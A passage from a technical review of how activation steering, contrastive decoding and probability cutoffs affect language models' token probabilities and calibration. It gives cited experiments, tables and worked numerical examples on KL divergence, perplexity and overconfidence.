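| Random | 4.9 | 5.1–5.3 | 5.7–6.1 |

At strength 1, the prompt-derived vectors raised the log loss by 0.41 to 0.64 nats per token. This increase is several hundred times the 0.001-nat limit, and it would equal the average KL divergence if the unsteered probabilities were right. Even random vectors added 0.06 to 0.10 nats. For one prompt-derived vector, the loss rose by 0.08, 0.41 and 1.06 nats at the three strengths, somewhat faster than the quadratic growth expected at small strengths.

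Perplexity does not distinguish between probability gained by target words and changes in the relative probabilities of other words. A rough calculation suggests that those relative probabilities changed a great deal. If steering had only boosted deception-related words, perplexities of 7.3 to 9.1 would mean that those words had taken roughly 34–47% of the probability at a typical position in a Wikipedia article, which is hard to believe.

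A vector can have a stronger effect and still do less damage. One prompt-derived vector raised the average fabrication score on a 100-point scale from 6.2 to 84.8, with a perplexity of 9.1. Its response-derived counterpart raised the score only to 41.0, with a perplexity of 14.5. All the vectors had the same length at a given strength, so the comparison with the random vectors shows that length explains little of the damage. These results come from one model, and deception may be an unusually disruptive concept to steer.

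Other perplexity figures are for text the steered model wrote itself. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B at every token to reduce toxicity raised the perplexity of its responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 23.0 to 48.6. Using a prompt instead gave 24.1. Steering therefore affected ordinary requests, but because the text changed, the increase does not measure how the probabilities of a fixed text moved.

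Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotated activations within a fixed plane instead of adding a vector. They tested angles every 10 degrees around the circle and measured the perplexity of the steered model's output under the unsteered model. Perplexity was unstable in both of their 3-billion-parameter models. In Qwen2.5 3B, it was well above the unsteered level for more than half the circle. Rotating only the activations that already pointed towards the target feature kept perplexity lower and steadier.

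The logarithm of the original model's perplexity on steered text estimates H(q) + KL(q ‖ p), where p is the original distribution and q the steered one. It can fall when q becomes very concentrated, even if q moves away from p. Suppose p gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and steering puts all the probability on the first. The perplexity falls from 2.45 to 1.67, although the steered model now gives zero probability to tokens that were right 40% of the time. Vu and Nguyen found that perplexity fell below the unsteered level at angles that suppressed refusals. They attribute this to the original model assigning higher probability to compliant text than to refusals, which is plausible, but lower entropy could also contribute.

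### Where the divergence falls

Measuring KL divergence directly on unrelated text avoids these problems. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* to compare steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They averaged the divergence in the next-token distribution after each of 200 neutral WikiText-2 sentences, then compared the directions' effects at the same average divergence.

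Directions with equal side effects on neutral text differed greatly in how much they changed the targeted behaviour. For truthfulness, the direction that best detected true answers shifted the model's preference towards them by only 21–64% as much as the difference-of-means vector did. The amount of untargeted change that comes with a given change in behaviour therefore depends heavily on the choice of direction.

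Sadeghi and Becker warn that interventions with equal divergence on neutral text may not be equally disruptive elsewhere. Their test on PopQA, a set of factual questions, supports the warning. They steered the models towards "unknown" to make them abstain more often, and compared this with steering in a random direction that caused the same divergence on neutral text. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it did so in at least four. The table shows the rise in abstentions in percentage points.

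| Model | Uncertain errors, random direction | Uncertain errors, "unknown" | Confident errors, "unknown" | Correct answers, "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Steering affected some questions that the models had been answering correctly, most often in Llama. The random direction, which had no target, also changed uncertain answers more than confident ones. This is partly because, under the softmax, the same shift in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 much further than one near 1. The average shift over neutral sentences could look small because the model was confident in many of them, even if answers to hard questions moved much more.

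The effect also depends on position in the text. *Steering Externalities* reports an early peak in divergence on both ordinary and harmful instructions. Sadeghi and Becker measure at only one position, right after each sentence ends, so their measure would not reveal a pattern like this.

Steering can also change entropy directly. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identifies activation patterns that track how surprising the latest token was. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next-token distribution, and steering towards low surprise lowered it, in contexts with different starting entropies. This is not a side effect, because the steering targeted something close to entropy. However, if a style or emotion vector overlapped with these patterns, it could change the model's confidence about tokens unrelated to style or emotion.

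### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring side effects for every candidate vector takes many runs of the model. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether statistics that need less computation could identify troublesome vectors in advance. The vectors were the directions that sparse autoencoders assign to individual features. Duan took 300 features from each of four models, added each feature's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, and measured two properties.

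Stability is the average absolute cosine similarity between the logit change in each passage and the mean logit change over all passages. A value of 1 means the changes always lie along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the average length of the logit change. Like the collateral damage that Nguyen and colleagues measure, it reflects changes inside the model rather than in token probabilities.

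Duan fitted a linear model to statistics that can be computed without steering. These included how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its nearest neighbours, how often it was active alongside other features, and how large a change it would cause if it acted on the logits directly. On features left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.40 to 0.59 for a signed version of stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features that moved.

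Duan then used the predictions to choose groups of "clean" and "messy" features and steered with them on new passages.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

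The clean features were significantly more stable in GPT-2 and Pythia, and had significantly less collateral spread in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. The GPT-2 collateral result was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. The best single predictor varied by model, so a rule that works for one may not work for another. In Llama, a larger dictionary of features made the benefit of screening less stable.

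The low stability in the two larger models matters more for calibration than the success of the screening. If the readout were linear, a vector would change the logits by the same amount in every passage, and stability would be 1. The values near 0.2 in Gemma and Llama mean that the changes mostly pointed in different directions from one passage to the next, so no fixed offset per token could undo them. Stability may be higher in Pythia partly because Duan steered it at a point where only one layer remained.

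Duan also measured KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after steering. It averaged about 0.007 nats in Pythia, about 0.001 in Gemma and less than 0.0005 in GPT-2. In Gemma, the logit change had a length of about 34 despite the small divergence. This length is a poor guide to the effect on the output because it includes any shift common to all tokens, which softmax removes, and changes to tokens with almost no probability.

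By the 0.001-nat standard, the average GPT-2 feature was nearly harmless and the average Gemma feature was borderline, but steering this weak may not change behaviour noticeably. Of these three models, only GPT-2 showed a significant difference in KL divergence between the clean and messy groups, and both values were negligible. When Duan doubled the steering strength in GPT-2, the clean features remained more stable but no longer had significantly less collateral spread. These results do not yet show that the predictions can identify which vectors will preserve token probabilities at the strengths people use.

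## Whether fluent text and unchanged answers show that the probabilities are sound

Most evaluations of steering and logit arithmetic check whether the text still reads well and the answers are still right. A modified model can pass both checks while its probabilities are badly wrong, because very different distributions can produce the same text.

### The same answers with different confidence

Under greedy decoding, the output stays the same as long as the same token is the most probable at every step. On a four-option test, the probability of the top letter can be anything from just over 0.25 to 1. Suppose a model answers 66% of the questions correctly with a confidence of 66%. An intervention that leaves the top letters unchanged could raise its confidence to nearly 100% on every question, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 34 points, or lower it to 26%, giving an ECE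 of 40 points. Greedy accuracy would still be 66% in both cases.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured a shift in confidence that could not be seen in accuracy. They studied visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which uses the same multimodal (image and text) model as both expert and amateur, giving the expert the original image and the amateur a noisy copy. They asked LLaVA-v1.5-7B 9,000 yes/no questions from the POPE test about whether an object is in an image.

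The original model answered "Yes" 3,710 times, and 93% of those answers were right. VCD raised the log-odds of "Yes" by an average of 3.60 on the correct answers and 3.32 on the wrong ones. The median log-odds had been 3.16, so this shift would take a typical "Yes" from a probability of 96% to 99.9%. VCD made the model more confident in 96.5% of the wrong answers. Greedy accuracy over all 9,000 questions fell only from 85.5% to 85.0%. It could not reflect the extra confidence, because raising the probability of "Yes" does not change an answer that was already "Yes".

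### How the plausibility cutoff keeps text fluent

The plausibility cutoff keeps only tokens whose expert probability is at least c times the top token's. Li and colleagues introduced the rule and set c at 0.1. It prevents two kinds of mistake. In one example, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur, so its ratio of expert to amateur probability was higher than any sensible token's. In another, both models gave the second half of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its ratio was only about 1 and much less likely tokens could outscore it. The cutoff removes "NetMessage" in the first case and leaves the ending of "unicorn" as the only candidate in the second.

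Removing the cutoff in a GPT-2 XL experiment lowered MAUVE, a score of up to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0.92 to 0.01 and raised perplexity from 17.8 to about 200,000. The contrast alone therefore does not produce fluent text. Newer methods still use the cutoff, including *MACD* (2026), which applies contrastive decoding to video.

The cutoff can also hide errors in the probabilities of the retained tokens. Suppose the three tokens in the earlier example are possible answers, and the expert's probabilities are exactly right. The contrast alone raised the probability of A to 0.77, and a cutoff with a threshold of 0.2 also removes C.

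| | Expert | After the cutoff | After the cutoff and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that a sampled answer is right | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Overconfidence in A | none | 7 points | 20 points |

Sampled answers become more accurate as the probabilities become less accurate. Sampling from the expert gives A 60% of the time, and A is right in 60% of cases, so A contributes 0.36 to the chance of a right answer. B and C add 0.09 and 0.01, for a total of 0.46. Moving probability to A raises this total, up to 0.60 if A is always chosen, so an evaluator who counted only right answers would see steady improvement.

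The cutoff divides each retained token's probability by m, the total probability of the retained tokens. If p is the expert's distribution and q the truncated one, KL(q ‖ p) is −ln m, which is only 0.11 nats here. KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, because q gives zero probability to at least one token that has nonzero probability under p. A small KL divergence after a cutoff therefore means little unless the researcher states its direction.

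The cutoff always removes every token except the top one if the top token's probability is above 1/(1 + c), which is 0.909 for c = 0.1. On a yes/no question with no other likely tokens, it leaves answers below that probability unchanged and raises those above it to 1. *Mixture of Decoding* (2025), a method for models that take images, sets c to 0.5, so an answer with a probability of 0.67 is raised to 1. It describes the cutoff as a way to "calibrate the output distribution", but this is not calibration in the statistical sense.

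### What truncation removes from human text

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news to measure how often truncation removes the word the person wrote. The rules they tested discard unlikely tokens and renormalise. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. The relative cutoff used in contrastive decoding also discards unlikely tokens and renormalises, but they did not test it.

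| Rule | Probability of retained tokens before renormalising | Share of human tokens retained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 most likely tokens | 82% | 81.2% |
| 50 most likely tokens | 92% | 91.9% |
| Nucleus sampling, total of 0.9 | 92% | 91.2% |
| All tokens above 0.0003 | 96% | 95.8% |

The first two columns of figures nearly match, so the original models were about right on how often people choose a token from the retained set. Renormalising raises the probability the model gives that set to 100%, which is about 19 percentage points too high when only the ten most likely tokens are kept. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that matching averages do not establish that a model is calibrated, since errors on individual tokens could cancel out.

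Human writers' choices are also spread unevenly across the model's ranking of tokens. The median human token ranked first or second, but the mean rank was between 50 and 155. Truncation does little harm at most positions, but it removes good words where many would fit.

### How much of the gain comes from the cutoff

If truncation alone makes sampled answers more accurate, the gains of contrastive decoding over plain sampling may come from the cutoff rather than the contrast. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested this on multimodal models by comparing plain sampling, sampling with the cutoff but no contrast, and three contrastive methods that include the cutoff. The contrastive methods were VCD; instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), whose amateur run uses a misleading instruction; and self-introspective decoding (SID), whose amateur run keeps only the least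 relevant parts of the image. The figures below are average accuracies over three sets of POPE questions about GQA images.

| Method | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | Qwen-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 78.7% | 81.1% | 78.2% |
| Cutoff only | 80.1% | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| ICD | 79.7% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| SID | 79.9% | 82.4% | 79.3% |
| VCD | 80.6% | 83.3% | 80.2% |

The cutoff alone beat ICD and SID on all three models and achieved 62–75% of VCD's gain. Yin and colleagues slightly overstate the cutoff's effect on VCD when they attribute nearly all of the gains to it.

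They explain the effect with the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?" LLaVA gave "No", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. With a threshold of 0.1, the cutoff removes any answer with less than a tenth of the top answer's probability, which here is 9.12%. It therefore removes "Yes", and the probability of "No" rises to 100%. If the model is right in 91.2% of such cases, plain sampling gives the right answer 84% of the time and the cutoff raises this to 91.2%, but the model is then overconfident by nearly nine points.

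Their conclusion that the cutoff reduces sampling to greedy search holds for the cell phone question but not for the results as a whole. On the hardest set of GQA questions, LLaVA 7B scored 75.1% with plain sampling, 76.3% with the cutoff and 80.9% with greedy search, so the cutoff closed only about a fifth of the gap. Many of the sampling errors probably come from questions where the model is less than 90.9% confident, which a threshold of 0.1 does not affect.

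Bendre and colleagues extended the test to captions for 500 photographs. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image, so lower is better. The cutoff was 0.1 wherever the method used one.

| Method | LLaVA 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
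| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The cutoff alone closed 54% of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on LLaVA and more than 90% on the other two models. VCD and SID also include the cutoff but did worse than the cutoff alone in five of the six comparisons, because the contrast cancelled out much of its benefit.

The captions with the fewest errors can differ from the greedy ones. In a separate test with 60 open-ended questions, Bendre and colleagues measured how much the words of each answer overlapped with those of the greedy answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For LLaVA, the overlap was 0.34 for plain sampling, 0.41 with a threshold of 0.1 and 0.97 with a threshold of 1. The usual threshold of 0.1 therefore moves the text only slightly towards greedy decoding. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if the most likely word has a probability of 0.45,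 sampling still chooses a different word more than half the time.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's logit adjustments with random noise of the same mean and variance, and kept the cutoff. The share of LLaVA captions with a false object fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. The noise was small, so this result is probably close to that of sampling with the cutoff alone. But it shows that VCD's particular adjustments did not improve the captions.

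The cutoff cannot explain changes under greedy decoding, because it never removes the top token. Yin and colleagues trace those changes to a general push towards "Yes". VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set of questions where LLaVA said "Yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on a set where LLaVA already said "Yes" too often. Bendre and colleagues then added the same constant, 0.84, to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question, without using a contrast. Accuracy reached 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.9% for the best contrastive method. The comparison slightly favours the constant, since they chose it using the test questions.

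The intercept in Platt scaling also adds a constant, so a push towards "Yes" could improve calibration in a model biased towards "No". VCD's average push on questions the model already answered "Yes" was more than four times the best constant. Neither study measured calibration error.

### Evidence from text-only models

The evidence that the contrast itself helps is stronger on mathematics problems. O'Brien and Lewis found gains on GSM8K with greedy decoding, so the cutoff cannot explain them.

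With sampling, the cutoff alone helped when the model wrote one solution to each problem, as expected from the multimodal results. It gave no benefit when the model wrote many solutions and the most common answer was chosen, because a majority vote already filters out most unlucky draws. Full contrastive decoding still helped in that setting, raising accuracy with 20 solutions from 68.0% to 74.0%.

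This is good evidence that contrast can provide useful information about which answer is right, but it doesn't show whether an answer that receives 80% of the votes is right 80% of the time.

### Fluency scored by another model

Researchers often measure the fluency of steered text by having another model rate it, or by computing its perplexity under the unsteered model. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) did both in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered Llama 3.2 3B, with greedy decoding, to emphasise values such as social justice in answers to questions about climate change. They also tested a correction that reduces how much steering towards one value affects the others.

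Perplexity was computed by running the model, with steering off, on each response without the question. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5 and was instructed to judge only writing quality. The figures are averages over answers to 50 questions.

| | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.27 | 4.16 |
| Ordinary steering | 2.48 | 3.98 |
| Corrected steering | 2.60 | 4.00 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the steered text is fluent, and the perplexity figures support this. A perplexity of 2.48 means that the unsteered model gave the steered model's tokens a typical probability of about 0.40, compared with 0.44 for its own tokens. Nonsense would have had a much higher perplexity.

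The perplexity calculation does not use the steered model's own probabilities. Multiplying all the model's logits by ten would push the probability of its top token close to 1 at nearly every position, but greedy decoding would still produce the same responses, with the same perplexity and fluency ratings. These scores measure whether the chosen tokens were plausible, not how much probability the steered model gave them.

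The fluency ratings also failed to reflect some changes in perplexity. In a further test on 100 questions, Pan and colleagues combined corrected steering with an instruction to emphasise the same value. Median perplexity rose from 2.48 with corrected steering alone to 2.79 with both, while the average fluency rating went from 3.97 to 4.01.

A more direct test is to measure perplexity on human-written text with steering on, as Luikham did with Wikipedia articles. Luikham's figures, unlike those of Pan and colleagues, depend on the steered probabilities.

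Machine-written passages that each read well can also differ from human writing in aggregate. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise machine-written text from its average log-probability under another model and the variety of its word sequences. Given one human and one machine text, the classifiers would pick out the machine text about 97% of the time on average. That average covers 1.8 million texts and many decoding settings, some of which tend to produce obvious repetition, so the figure may be lower for fluent text alone.

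### When only the text matters

Someone who only wants good text may not need sound probabilities. Li and colleagues designed contrastive decoding to search for text and never presented its scores as forecasts. Human raters preferred its output 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling's for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The scores worked better for search than for sampling. When Li and colleagues turned them into probabilities and sampled from them, MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

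*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* treats decoding as a decision problem, in which the best choice depends on how serious each possible error would be as well as on the probabilities. A rule can make good choices without producing accurate forecasts, so miscalibration need not be a concern when the output is a fixed piece of text that a person will read and check.

A user can also generate text with the modified distribution and take confidence from the original one. This adds almost no computation in contrastive decoding, which already computes the expert's logits, but steering would need a second run without the vector. The original model must be calibrated for this to work, and even then its confidence may not match the accuracy of the answers that the intervention selects.

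### Uses that depend on the probabilities

Sampling uses the probabilities directly. In the three-token example, 20 samples from the expert would include about 12 A's and have an 88% chance of including at least one C. After the cutoff and contrast, they would include about 16 A's, and C would never appear. Anyone who treats agreement between samples as confidence would be 80% confident in A when it is right 60% of the time.

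Abstention thresholds depend on the level of confidence. Suppose a medical system answers only when its confidence is at least 75%. The calibrated expert gives answer A 60% and would decline, but the modified model gives it 80%, so it would answer and be wrong in 40% of such cases. On yes/no questions, a cutoff of 0.1 also makes strict thresholds indistinguishable, because an answer with an original probability of 91.2% rises to 100% and passes both a 95% and a 99% threshold.

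Hashimoto and colleagues say a main reason to estimate uncertainty is routing, which means sending doubtful outputs to a human expert or a stronger model. If an intervention inflates confidence but preserves the outputs' ranking by confidence, the routing system only needs a new threshold. If the ranking reverses, as it did for some translations under contrastive decoding, the system would send the better translations for checking and accept the worse ones.

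Reranking generates several candidates and picks the one with the highest score, so only their order matters. The cutoff can change that order because it inflates probabilities by different amounts at different positions. Suppose one two-token candidate has a probability of 0.5 at each step, for an overall probability of 0.25, and the cutoff removes nothing at either step. Another has 0.4 at each step, for an overall probability of 0.16, but the retained tokens at those steps hold only 70% of the probability. Renormalising raises each 0.4 to 0.57 and the overall probability to 0.33, so the second candidate now ranks first.

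Changing how the answer options rank can also improve accuracy. When O'Brien and Lewis ranked multiple-choice options by contrastive scores, LLaMA-65B's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.0% on HellaSwag but went from 63.5% to 63.2% on MMLU. Some automated judges also use only the ranking. Pan and colleagues used a local Llama model to compare pairs of responses, and took the most likely of three verdict tokens. Inflated confidence would not affect those verdicts, but a general shift towards one of the tokens would.

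Likelihood-based evaluation scores a model by the probability it gives to real text. Any token the cutoff removes has infinite log loss. Even the least restrictive rule in the table from Garcés Arias and colleagues removed about 4% of the tokens in human-written text, so almost any long passage would have infinite loss.

Leaving out those tokens, whose loss is infinite, makes truncation appear to improve the forecasts. In the three-token example, the expert's average log loss is 0.74 nats over the cases where A or B is right. The truncated model's average is 0.64 nats on the same cases, even before any contrast, because truncation redistributes C's probability to A and B.
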